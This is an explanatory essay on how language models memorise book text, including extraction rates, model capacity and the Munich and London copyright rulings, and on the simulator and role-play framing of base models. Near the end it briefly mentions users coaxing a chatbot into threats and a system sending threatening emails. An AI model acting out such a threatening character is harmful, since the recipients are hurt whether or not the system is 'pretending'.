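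These percentages measure something weaker than the coverage figures in the 2025 study, though they look alarming beside the figures for most books. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over fifty tokens corresponds to about 38% per token. That is higher than the probability the model gave any passage of the author's new book, so it is good evidence that training on the old book left a trace. But a user sampling a thousand times a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be fairly sure of seeing the passage. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be reproduced word for word within 100,000 attempts.

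The 2026 study therefore reserves the term "extractable memorisation" for passages that exceed the baseline and can be extracted within a realistic number of tries. This is closer to what most people mean by a copy. It is doubtful whether the rest of the 68.5% even meets Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, which requires that someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy.

### What makes a model memorise more

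Later research has followed the approach of *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), which examined model size, duplication in the training data and the length of the opening given to the model. Newer measurements support all three factors but show that none gives a simple rule for individual books.

Repetition matters because a model adjusts its weights a little each time a text comes up in training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li on invented biographies. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits of information per weight, compared with about 1 bit for models trained on each fact 100 times. The Phi 4 result also suggests that repetition matters, since the model reproduced only passages that have copies all over the web.

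Larger models generally memorise more. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, while the version with 8 billion had memorised much less. But size can't explain why coverage of *Harry Potter* at the 1% threshold rose from 25% in Llama 1 to 91% in Llama 3.1, because the two models are almost the same size. Some other part of the training, such as the amount or mix of text, must have changed. The small Pythia model even had slightly higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* at the 50% threshold than either Llama model.

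A longer opening makes it easier to recover what a model has memorised, but it doesn't add anything to the weights. Carlini and his co-authors described some strings as "hidden" in the model until the prompt contains enough of the surrounding text. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the opening from 25 to 800 tokens, coverage rose and then began to level off, but they could not recover long stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power* with any of the lengths they tried. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) raises the concern that most tests put nothing in the prompt except the opening. A rate measured that way may not carry over to other uses of the model.

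Developers can also reduce extraction after training. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes an added component that restricts the information passing through the network. In the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, this component substantially lowered extraction probabilities for four books, including *Animal Farm* and *The Fellowship of the Ring*. The text became harder to extract, but the weights may still encode it.

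### The capacity of a model

Extraction tests show what training text a model reproduces under particular prompts. Morris and colleagues instead asked how much information about its training data a model can hold. They separate "unintended memorisation", meaning information about particular training examples, from generalisation, meaning knowledge of the patterns behind them.

The measure relies on compression. Suppose a reference model, which has learned the general patterns of English, needs 125 bits to encode a passage, and the model under test needs only 10. The tested model holds about 115 bits of information specific to that passage. With ordinary text, the result depends on how good the reference model is, so the team first trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn.

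Each string was 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string 704 bits. The researchers trained small models with the same architecture as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on larger and larger sets of strings. The amount each model stored rose with the size of the set, then levelled off. For one model with 6.86 million weights, the limit was about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, enough for some 36,000 of the strings.

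Across models, storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits of precision per weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not add storage.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights has a capacity of 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained its 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on 15 trillion tokens, which at four bytes per token is about 60 terabytes of text. The model could hold at most 0.006% of that as raw text. Morris and colleagues put the data at only about 7 terabytes, which would make the share 0.05%. A model could store more by compressing the text, but even at 2.5 bits per token the 15 trillion tokens would take up 4.7 terabytes, more than a thousand times the model's capacity.

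The 3.6 figure may not hold for the 8-billion-weight model in the calculation, because the models in the random-string experiments had only 100,000 to 20 million weights. It is also a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to store the data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines earlier results into a range of 2 to 4 bits, while a similar experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8. At any of these values, the 8-billion-weight model has room for only a tiny fraction of its training text.

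Capacity is also an upper limit on what a model stores about particular examples, and real training may use it differently. When Morris and colleagues switched from random strings to web text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of room. With more text than that, memorisation of individual passages fell and predictions on new text improved. The team suggests that a model which can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them, and that this is where general patterns come from. (How far particular documents still influence a model's reasoning is a separate question.)

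Morris and colleagues' web-text experiments also appear to contradict the book results. As the training set grew, the share of training passages that the model could complete word for word fell until it nearly equalled the share for unseen passages. They concluded that in large datasets without duplicates, every successful extraction is due to generalisation. Cooper and colleagues object in their 2026 study that the "unseen" passages may have had near-duplicates in the training set, in which case the model could have memorised them too. Even if Morris and colleagues are right about their own data, they had carefully removed duplicates from it, so their result is weak evidence about a famous novel that appears on the web in thousands of quotations and pirated copies.

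### Why some books survive nearly whole

An average of 0.6% can come from a very uneven distribution. A model that stored one book in every 200 word for word and nothing from the other 199 would average 0.5%.

A single book takes up very little of a model's capacity. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, or roughly 68,000 tokens. At 2.5 bits per token, it would take up about 21 kilobytes, which is 0.0006% of the estimated capacity of an 8-billion-weight model. If the model stored nothing else, it would have room for around 170,000 books of that length. The model therefore has enough capacity to store any one book, though not its whole training text.

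Which books a model stores probably depends on how much storing them reduces the training loss. A fifty-token passage takes about 125 bits of capacity, or 2.5 bits per token. Storing it saves at most 125 bits of loss if the passage occurs once in the training text and 125,000 bits if it occurs a thousand times. A rule of grammar saves a little on almost every sentence, so its total saving is larger still. A model with limited capacity would therefore do best to learn general rules first, then store heavily repeated texts, and give almost no space to wording that occurs once.

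Training doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, and Cooper and colleagues (2025) write that nobody fully understands why models memorise some texts and not others. But the pattern fits *Harry Potter* and *1984*, which people quote and copy constantly. It also suggests that developers influence what a model memorises when they remove duplicates or repeat some texts. The Olmo 3 team repeated its best web pages up to seven times.

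Llama 3.1 reproduces *1984* almost perfectly but hardly a line of *Sandman Slim*, although both books were in its training data. This unevenness is hard to reconcile with Chiang's comparison to a blurry JPEG, because a JPEG encoder applies the same rules to every part of a picture and so blurs the whole image. The model may still have stored the plot or character names of *Sandman Slim*, which would be closer to what Chiang meant by blur, but tests of exact wording can't detect that.

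## Whether a model's weights count as a copy

The argument for calling a model's weights a copy of a book assumes that the book's text can be recovered from the weights, and that anything from which a text can be recovered contains a copy of it. Experiments can test the first assumption. For Llama 3.1, it is true of *1984* and, as far as anyone has shown, false of *Sandman Slim*. The second assumption depends on what "copy" means, and a few hard cases show that it needs a condition.

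### What recovering a text proves

An MP3 file contains no sound, only numbers that a player turns into something close to the original recording, but people still call it a copy of the song. Lemley and Cooper point out that American copyright law allows for this, since a copy can be something that people perceive "with the aid of a machine or device". So it doesn't matter that nobody can read a novel by looking at a model's weights, or that the recovered text differs slightly from the original. When Llama 3.1 produced *Harry Potter*, its version was a 99.2% match for the researchers' reference text. Most of the differences were in formatting or in the use of American instead of British spellings.

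A random generator can produce a text without containing it. A monkey at a typewriter will eventually type every book, but nobody thinks the typewriter contains them. Lemley and Cooper give Microsoft Word and the digits of pi as similar cases. Word can produce *Hamlet* only if someone types it in. The digits of pi are already there, but as far as mathematicians can tell they behave like random digits. A given run of ten digits therefore typically first appears around the ten-billionth place, and writing down that position takes about ten digits. As with Cowen's toothpick, the instructions for finding a text would be about as long as the text.

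An MP3 player adds nothing about the particular song, whereas a person searching the digits of pi for a text has to supply the whole text in another form. The claim therefore needs the condition that the method of recovery supplies much less information than the text contains. Language models meet this condition to different degrees. Even when a model produces a fifty-token passage only once in a thousand tries, most of the information comes from the weights.

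Encryption shows that a copy can be present but out of reach. The key to an encrypted novel might be 32 bytes long, which is far too short to hold the story, so the novel must be in the file even though nobody can read it without the key. (The exception is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message. With a suitable pad, someone could turn the same scrambled file into any other novel of that length, so the file alone isn't a copy of any of them.)

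A chat product with an output filter is more like the ordinary encrypted file, because the filter can hide a passage from users without removing it from the weights. Lemley and Cooper suggest that American courts might treat such an inaccessible copy as too trivial to infringe copyright, although this would extend existing doctrine.

The prompt can also supply part of the text. If a user pastes in a whole poem and asks for it back, the output is no evidence about the weights, but if the user types only the first line, the remaining lines are evidence. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) takes this concern further and argues for judging copyright by a model's outputs. Lemley and Cooper describe the paper's comparison with brain scans, where a separate program has to infer a recognisable picture from the signals. They reply that in extraction the model itself generates the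 passage, without a separate program, and that a properly designed test rules out the prompt as the source.

A person who knows a poem by heart also meets the condition, because a listener can get the whole poem by giving her only the title. Most people would still hesitate to call her a copy of the poem. That probably has more to do with the fact that nobody can duplicate her memory and hand it out than with whether the poem is in it. Anyone can download Llama 3.1, and if its weights contain *1984*, each download makes another copy of the novel. The comparison with human learning may be a reason for the law to treat models leniently, but it doesn't show that the text is missing from the weights.

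### Song lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

In November 2025 two European courts ruled on the question a week apart and reached opposite conclusions.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages rights for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. Digital Magazin's *KI-Training Urheberrecht* reports that on 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on two counts. The court held that memorising the lyrics in the model was a reproduction under German copyright law, and that displaying recognisable passages to users was a further infringement. German law has an exception for text and data mining, but the court held that it covers preparatory copies made for analysis, not the lasting incorporation of a work into a model. It also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs.

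The same chamber ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026, in a case about six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Rasputin". This time GEMA sued over the music rather than the lyrics. Suno had admitted training on the songs, according to Groove's *Musik-KI-Anbieter Suno vor Gericht* (2026), and the court again found that the model contained reproductions.

The Suno case is also a good test of how much of a song the prompt supplies. As DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO* explains, GEMA entered each song's original lyrics, title and style, but no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Suno denied that the songs were recognisable in the outputs, and attributed any similarities to learned patterns and to prompts that narrowed the possible results. The lyrics do narrow them, because their syllables and stresses limit the rhythm. But lyrics don't determine the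 melody, so if a recognisable tune comes out, a good part of it must have come from the weights.

In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability didn't deny copying Getty's photographs for training, but its witnesses testified that all the training took place on servers outside the UK. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, this left Getty little option but to drop its claim about training. Getty also dropped its claim about the generated images after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question.

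That left the narrower question of whether the model itself was an "infringing copy". British law restricts importing and distributing such copies, and Getty argued that the model was one because its weights were a transformed version of the photographs. Stability replied that the weights encoded statistical relationships and that nobody could turn them back into the original images, according to BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion*. On 4 November the High Court ruled for Stability. Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* reports that the judge held that an infringing copy must at some point have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, and that the model never had. Lemley and Cooper quote a passage from the judgment, according to which the weights don't directly store pixel values and any one training image has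 only a limited effect on them.

The courts applied different laws to different facts. The Munich court considered particular lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. In London, the claim about outputs was no longer part of the case, and the argument was about a model's relation to millions of photographs.

Image models don't directly store pixel values, but this is weak evidence that they contain no copies. Llama 3.1 doesn't directly store the letters of *1984* either, and it can still produce the book. The limited effect of any one image on the model is better evidence, but this applies only to typical images. Stable Diffusion had memorised at least one picture, the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. The London ruling is therefore plausible for most of Getty's photographs, but it doesn't establish that image models never contain copies.

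Neither dispute is over. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had appealed, and the Suno ruling was also open to appeal when Groove reported it. In December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the "infringing copy" question, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026, and on 23 November Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as current. American courts have ruled on whether training is fair use, but Lemley and Cooper write that those courts have not yet decided whether a model contains a copy.

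### Learned patterns and stored text

OpenAI said that the Munich ruling rested on a misunderstanding. According to Deutschlandfunk, the company said that models learn statistical relationships from very large datasets and use them to generate new results, and don't store copies of their training data that anyone could simply call up. Suno and Stability said much the same in court.

This is partly right, because the weights have no labelled section for *1984*, and Lemley and Cooper note that even the people who build models usually can't tell where a given piece of information is. But a learned pattern is also a stored text if it is specific enough to determine each successive word of a novel. English allows countless ways to continue the opening of *Harry Potter*, and Llama 3.1 gives nearly all the probability to the one in the book.

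The developers' description fits the training data as a whole much better. Lemley and Cooper quote Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, boasting in 2022 that the company had compressed 2 billion images, about 100 terabytes, into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, and the colour of a single pixel normally takes three. A file that size could hold some whole pictures, but it can't hold a recognisable copy of every one.

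Cooper and Grimmelmann consider each work separately. In their view, a model that has memorised a work contains it and is a copy of it. They reject the idea that a model is a neutral tool, equally good at producing infringing and non-infringing outputs, so that only its users are to blame. They would also amend Chiang's JPEG analogy so that some parts of the image are blurrier than others, and the memorised parts are sharp or nearly so. This accounts for the difference between *1984* and *Sandman Slim*, but it makes the analogy less useful, because if any part of the image might be sharp, a reader can no longer use it to predict how sharp a particular book will be.

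### How easily the work comes out

In a later article, Cooper and Lemley are more cautious about the law. They expect American courts to adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work if and only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. By this test, Llama 3.1 contains *Harry Potter* and *1984*, because it can produce them from a short opening. As far as current methods can show, it doesn't contain *Sandman Slim*.

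The difficult cases are works that a model reproduces only after hundreds or thousands of tries. Lemley and Cooper accept that the model has memorised these works in the technical sense, but think it probably doesn't contain a copy in the legal sense. They compare what it stores to a set of ingredients, which become a copy only when the model generates the text.

They support this by considering the outputs that aren't copies. Suppose a model produces a memorised passage once in a thousand tries. If that passage was in the model all along, it may seem that the other 999 outputs were too, and everything else the model could write. The model would then contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe.

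Lemley and Cooper also give a reply to this argument. The memorised passage might have a probability of one in a thousand and each of the others one in a hundred million, which makes the memorised one clearly different. The reply is more convincing than the argument, because the evidence that a passage is stored is how much more probable the weights make it than the alternatives, not how many alternatives there are.

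The functional test also depends on the search method. Beam search keeps several of the most likely continuations at each step instead of sampling one token. If a passage has a probability of 0.1%, sampling can take a thousand tries to produce it, but beam search will often return it on the first try because every alternative is even less likely. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that the test's result for a given model may change as extraction methods improve.

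But it would be odd for an unchanged file to become a copy of a novel because somebody wrote a better search program. They themselves say that memorised text is in the weights whether or not anyone can extract it. Ease of extraction is therefore better understood as evidence of a copy, or as a measure of how much the copy matters, than as what makes something a copy.

Lemley and Cooper call their own conclusion unsatisfying and would prefer a rule about what models output. (Lemley has represented defendants in copyright cases against Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic, though he had no clients as of July 2026.)

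The copy framing is true of some works and not others, and it can be more or less true of a single work. It is false of a whole model. Lemley and Cooper know of no model that contains copies of everything it was trained on, and Llama 3.1 is far too small to contain them all.

The framing also does little to explain what happened when researchers gave Llama 3.1 the first few sentences of *Sandman Slim*. The model continued in the first person as a hard-drinking killer who had spent eleven years in Hell and introduced himself as James Stark, known to his friends as Sandman Slim. Both names are in Kadrey's book and neither was in the prompt, so the model had kept something from the novel. But it wrote a new monologue for Kadrey's narrator rather than reproducing the book's text.

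## From predicting text to modelling what wrote it: the simulator framing

Llama 3.1 continued the opening of *Sandman Slim* with a monologue that sounds like the book's narrator but isn't in the book, so storing the novel's sentences can't explain it. The simulator framing offers an explanation in which the model has learned the habits of whatever produces text, and the prompt selects which habits it continues.

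The name comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. After using GPT-3 to write texts of up to hundreds of pages, janus thought that the usual categories for AI systems fitted it badly. GPT-3 wasn't an agent with a goal of its own, nor was it an oracle, a system meant to give true answers, because it would just as readily continue a lie if that fitted the text. It could behave like either for a while, depending on the prompt.

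### The rule and the things it runs

A simulator, in janus's sense, is a model that has learned to predict its training data and that someone then uses to generate more. The software samples a token from the model's predictions, adds it to the text and repeats. The model is the rule that carries the text from one state to the next. A simulacrum (plural simulacra) is anything that appears in the text while the model is running, such as a character, an author's voice, two people arguing or even a thunderstorm in a story.

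janus explains the difference with an exam. A student sits a test, and everything her brain and hand do obeys the laws of physics. If she fails, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course, because another student who obeys the same laws may pass. In the same way, a wrong answer from GPT-3 shows that one particular text, continued by this rule, led to a wrong answer. Some other opening might have led to the right one, so a single failed test is weak evidence about what a base model can do.

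janus acknowledges a gap in the analogy with physics. The student's brain is part of the physical world, so a full physical description of that world includes what is needed to work out what she does next. A page of text leaves out nearly everything about the person who wrote it. The case for the simulator framing depends on the idea that a model continuing the page makes up for this missing information by inferring what wrote it.

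### The argument in steps

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote an informal version of this idea from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. They call the intuition natural but not formal. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. What comes next in a text depends on a hidden source, meaning who or what is producing the text, for what purpose and in what setting.
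2. The best possible predictor gives each next token the probability that results from weighing up all the possible sources.
3. Training moves a model towards the best possible predictor.
4. A trained model therefore infers the likely source of a prompt and continues the text as that source would.

The claim that text depends on its source is empirical, and it's hardly controversial for most text. The source also has to stay the same for a while if a good guess about it is to help predict later tokens. Web pages mostly meet this condition. For example, a page that starts as a recipe usually remains one.

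The claim about the best predictor is a theorem of probability. For any set of possible sources,

P(next token | text) = Σ P(source | text) × P(next token | source, text),

where the sum runs over the sources. Because a logarithmic loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, the best predictor must output exactly these numbers. But the theorem concerns only the output. Two programs can produce the same probabilities in different ways, and one of them might contain nothing that anyone would recognise as a list of sources.

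Assuming that training produces the best possible predictor is an idealisation. Training does reduce the loss, but a real model has a limited number of weights and does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may fall well short of the optimum. Even a model that gets 95% of the way there might not work the same way as an optimal one.

So only experiments can show how far the conclusion holds for a given model. An imperfect predictor might get most of its accuracy from surface cues, such as words that tend to occur together, without forming anything like a guess about the writer.

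### An encyclopaedist, a joker and a conspiracist

As an example of what the formula requires, suppose that only three kinds of people write about the shape of the Earth, and that the prompt is "You'll never guess what shape the Earth is. It's". Encyclopaedists write 60% of the texts but would rarely open like this. Jokers and conspiracists write the other 40% and are much more likely to do so.

| Source | Share before the prompt | Chance of writing the prompt | Product | Share after the prompt | Chance of "round" next |
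|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedist | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.26 | 0.9 |
| Joker | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Conspiracist | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.22 | 0.1 |

Multiplying each writer's initial share by the chance of that writer producing the prompt gives the products, which add up to 0.023. Dividing each product by this total gives the shares after the prompt. (This is Bayes' rule.) The ideal predictor then gives "round" a probability of

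0.26 × 0.9 + 0.52 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.1 ≈ 0.52.

This figure blends three writers, whose shares change once the software draws a token. If it draws "round", the encyclopaedist's share rises to 0.45 and the conspiracist's falls to 0.04. If it draws anything else, the encyclopaedist's share falls to 0.05 and the conspiracist's rises to 0.41. The text then looks more like the work of a conspiracist, so later words will probably lean that way too. Two runs from the same prompt can therefore read like the work of different writers, even though the model's weights are the same and nobody chose a writer at the start.

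Word-for-word copying also fits the formula. When the prompt is the opening of *1984*, nearly all the weight goes to one source, the novel, which determines every token. With the opening of *Sandman Slim*, the continuation looks as if the weight went to a hard-boiled narrator with a particular name and past, who could say many different things next.

### Learning a task from examples

Researchers had used hidden sources to explain language models before janus's essay. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) investigated why GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, even though nobody had trained it to learn tasks this way. For example, when a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

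They attribute this to the many short biographies in the training text, which move from name to nationality to occupation. To predict these well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. The list of names and nationalities resembles a biography enough for the same inference to work, even though a biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

The proof of this applies to an idealised model that fits its training text exactly. If each example in the prompt adds more evidence about the task than the awkward jumps between examples take away, the model's best guess becomes optimal as the number of examples grows. This happens because each example multiplies the odds of a wrong source by a factor that averages less than 1. If the factor is a half, ten examples reduce those odds to 1/1,024 of their starting value.

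To see whether networks that don't fit their data exactly behave the same way, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents in a made-up language, with about 10 million tokens in all. Each document followed one of five hidden sets of rules about which token tends to come after which. Small networks trained on these documents did better at the task when the prompt contained more and longer examples. This ability vanished when every training document followed the same rules, and also when the documents were random, even though the random documents contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The networks therefore needed documents from different, stable sources, rather than just varied text.

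The networks also failed on prompts that followed five new sets of rules. This fits the idea that a model can only select among sources it was trained on. But *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which transformers (the type of network behind current language models) closely matched an ideal Bayesian predictor and also handled kinds of mathematical function absent from their training. The failure may be limited to networks trained on only five sources.

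The results suggest that low loss doesn't guarantee good inference, since two networks can predict ordinary documents about equally well but differ a lot in how well they handle an unusual one. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer reached a loss of 1.33 on held-out text and solved 81% of the longest prompts. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but solved 96%. Rearranging the same four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10% to 40%, although a reasoner who treated them as separate pieces of evidence would ignore their order.

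### Networks that track who is writing

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, looked inside a neural network for an estimate of who wrote a text. He imagined an encyclopaedia written by three groups, with a single author for each article. The first group believes one set of statements, the second believes a different set, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained an LSTM on them without indicating who wrote what.

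The articles the network then produced mostly kept to one point of view. About 31% were consistent with the first group's beliefs, 33% with the second's, and 36% only with the authors who believe everything. A simple classifier identified the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on articles not used to train it.

A readout like this shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for articles by the first group, and 89% of the time it went on to produce statements that this group believes. This shows that the network's internal estimate of the author was affecting the text.

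The experiment also shows why it can be a mistake to ask what a base model believes. The encyclopaedia as a whole contradicts itself, and so does the network from one article to the next. Each article is still mostly consistent because it has one author.

Real text is messier than lists of statements. Andreas's clearest example of it is a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write glowing or damning reviews. This is good evidence that a network can learn an aspect of what a writer wants to convey and then use it. The aspect is fairly shallow, though, because reviewers tend to reveal their opinion with words like "awful".

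Andreas found signs of finer-grained modelling in a version of GPT-3. In his prompt, a character called Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, the continuation had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration before, the continuation had Pat predict that the ball would land first, and added that this was wrong. The same model also produced a narrator who contradicted herself, saying that she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died and that her mother always made it for her when she was little. Andreas regards such errors as failures to maintain a coherent author. The model is several years old, so its errors are a poor guide to current models, but they show that a model can succeed at inferring a source in one passage and fail in another.

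### The shape of an ideal observer's beliefs

Nobody can say what the ideal guess about a web page's author is. Shai and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers on sequences from simple artificial processes, for which they could calculate the ideal beliefs exactly.

The simplest process in their paper repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who knows this but starts reading at an unknown point in the cycle first gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If she reads a 0, she now thinks it twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as the random digit, because the random digit is 0 only half the time. If a 1 follows, she knows that it is the fixed 1 and that the next digit will be random.

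Her prediction for that digit is 50/50, just as it was before she had read anything, but she now knows that the digit after it will be 0. An ideal observer's beliefs can therefore contain more than a forecast of the next token, and a network that keeps only that forecast will make a worse prediction one step later.

In one experiment, the researchers used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which hidden state the process is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The ideal beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal. The researchers recorded the 64 numbers at the transformer's last layer for every possible input and found a linear map from those numbers to points in the triangle that reproduced the fractal.

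Because a regression on 64 numbers might seem able to draw almost any shape, the team fitted the map to only 20% of the data. It still gave the right picture for the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the whole figure collapsed into the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

Another process produced two random digits followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process can be in 36 states of belief, many of which lead to the same forecast for the next token. If the transformer represented only its forecasts, beliefs that lead to the same forecast would look alike inside it. But distances between its representations matched distances between ideal beliefs closely, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), and distances between next-token forecasts poorly, with an R²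 of 0.31. The researchers found the beliefs only when they combined all the layers, because no single layer represented them fully.

This is the most precise evidence for the simulator framing, but it comes from networks far smaller than ChatGPT, trained on processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, the ideal beliefs would need far more dimensions than the network has, so a model could at best hold a compressed version of them. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network uses these beliefs to update its predictions. Someone has since built a transformer by hand that solves the 36-belief task perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs, so good prediction doesn't logically require the structure that training happened to produce in the team's networks.

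### Beliefs that drift

An ideal observer's belief before seeing the next word must equal the average of her possible beliefs after seeing it, weighted by how likely each is. In the example of the three writers, drawing "round", which happens 52% of the time, raises the encyclopaedist's share from 0.26 to 0.45, and drawing anything else lowers it to 0.05. The weighted average of these two values is 0.26 again. The observer may change her mind a great deal, but she can't expect to change it in a particular direction, because if she did, she should have changed it already. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

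*AutoElicit* (2024) cites experiments in which language models violated this property on data whose order carries no information. Any Bayesian learner must satisfy it on such data, so the researchers who ran the experiments concluded that learning from examples in a prompt isn't Bayesian. Their result is evidence against reading the formula as a literal account of what models compute. It is much weaker evidence against the looser claim that models form rough guesses about the source and write accordingly, since a reader can weigh evidence badly and still recognise that a conspiracist wrote a text.

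Post-trained assistants are further from the ideal. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained on human feedback predict ordinary text worse than their base models, even after some retraining on that task. The argument from prediction therefore applies most directly to base models.

### Role play and the game of twenty questions

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) start by comparing a chatbot to someone playing a part, which most people will find easier to understand than simulation. The prompt describes a character and gives some sample lines, and the model continues in that character. People can then use words such as "believes" and "wants" for the character without applying them to the network.

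But an actor usually knows the part before going on stage. A model has only the text so far, which fits many characters, and each new line narrows them down. The paper suggests improvised theatre as a better comparison. Following janus, it also describes the situation as a "superposition" of simulacra, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters consistent with the conversation. The shares in the table of writers are a small example of such a distribution.

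They illustrate this with twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object and sticks to it. A model doesn't need to pick one, because it can keep its answers consistent while leaving the object open. Suppose it has said that the object is metal, fits in a pocket and isn't worth much. A key, a teaspoon and a small coin would all fit. The guesser gives up and asks what the object was, and the model says it was a key. If the guesser then regenerates that reply, the model may say it was a coin instead. If it had settled on a key at the start, it should have named the key again.

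However, the outcome depends on the temperature setting. Close to zero, the model would name the same object every time, even though it hadn't chosen it at the start. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a system could easily have a hidden place to write down its object. Models that reason in writing before they answer have such a place, so the test works best on models that reply straight away.

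Role play can explain some false statements that have little to do with blurry storage. "Role play with large language models" describes a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which can't look up the date. It says that France are the champions. A well-informed person would have said the same between the 2018 and 2022 tournaments, so the model hasn't garbled anything. So the speaker a model imitates belongs to a particular time, as well as having a particular personality.

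### Emulations and agents

The simulator framing doesn't require a language model to contain a working replica of a writer's brain, or of the whole Earth, which it runs forward to predict what the person will write, though the word "simulation" leads some readers to imagine one. In janus's account, the text is what changes, by one token at each step, and how the network arrives at that token is a separate question. Shanahan and colleagues likewise take no position on whether a network explicitly represents the characters it can play.

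One of janus's defenders illustrates the difference with weather forecasts. Traditional forecasting software divides the atmosphere into many cells and calculates the physics of how they interact. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system, makes good forecasts without calculating that physics, because it has learned from past weather how conditions usually develop. A language model would be a simulator in the same sense as GraphCast. It would also share GraphCast's weakness, since learned patterns may fail in conditions that differ from the past.

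Imitating a character involves more than working out what the character would do next. A critic of the essay pointed out that an actor playing a historical figure thinks about the period and about which scenes will be hard to play. She may also solve a problem with her own knowledge and then present the solution as the character's. A model could do similar things, and anyone who pictures it as simply becoming the character would miss them.

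The framing also separates the model from an agent, a system that acts to bring about some goal. Characters can have goals, but in a story about a smuggler and a customs officer, the same model writes both, and it will write either one's defeat if the plot seems to be heading that way. janus adds that a base model is scored on predicting text that already exists, and nobody samples from it during base training. It therefore can't improve its score by steering the text towards something more predictable, as an agent that cared about prediction would try to do.

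Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model is a simulator with no agency, beliefs or goals of its own, so users who coax a chatbot into making threats haven't uncovered its true voice. But they accept that the difference between acting and pretending to act starts to look unimportant once a system can send emails. A threatening email does the same damage even if the system is only pretending. The argument from training also doesn't cover post-training, which samples a model's answers and rewards some of them.

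### Predictors and imitators

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, argues that training sets a language model a harder task than imitating people. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The person who wrote that line chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If the primes had several hundred digits, no known method could factor their product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

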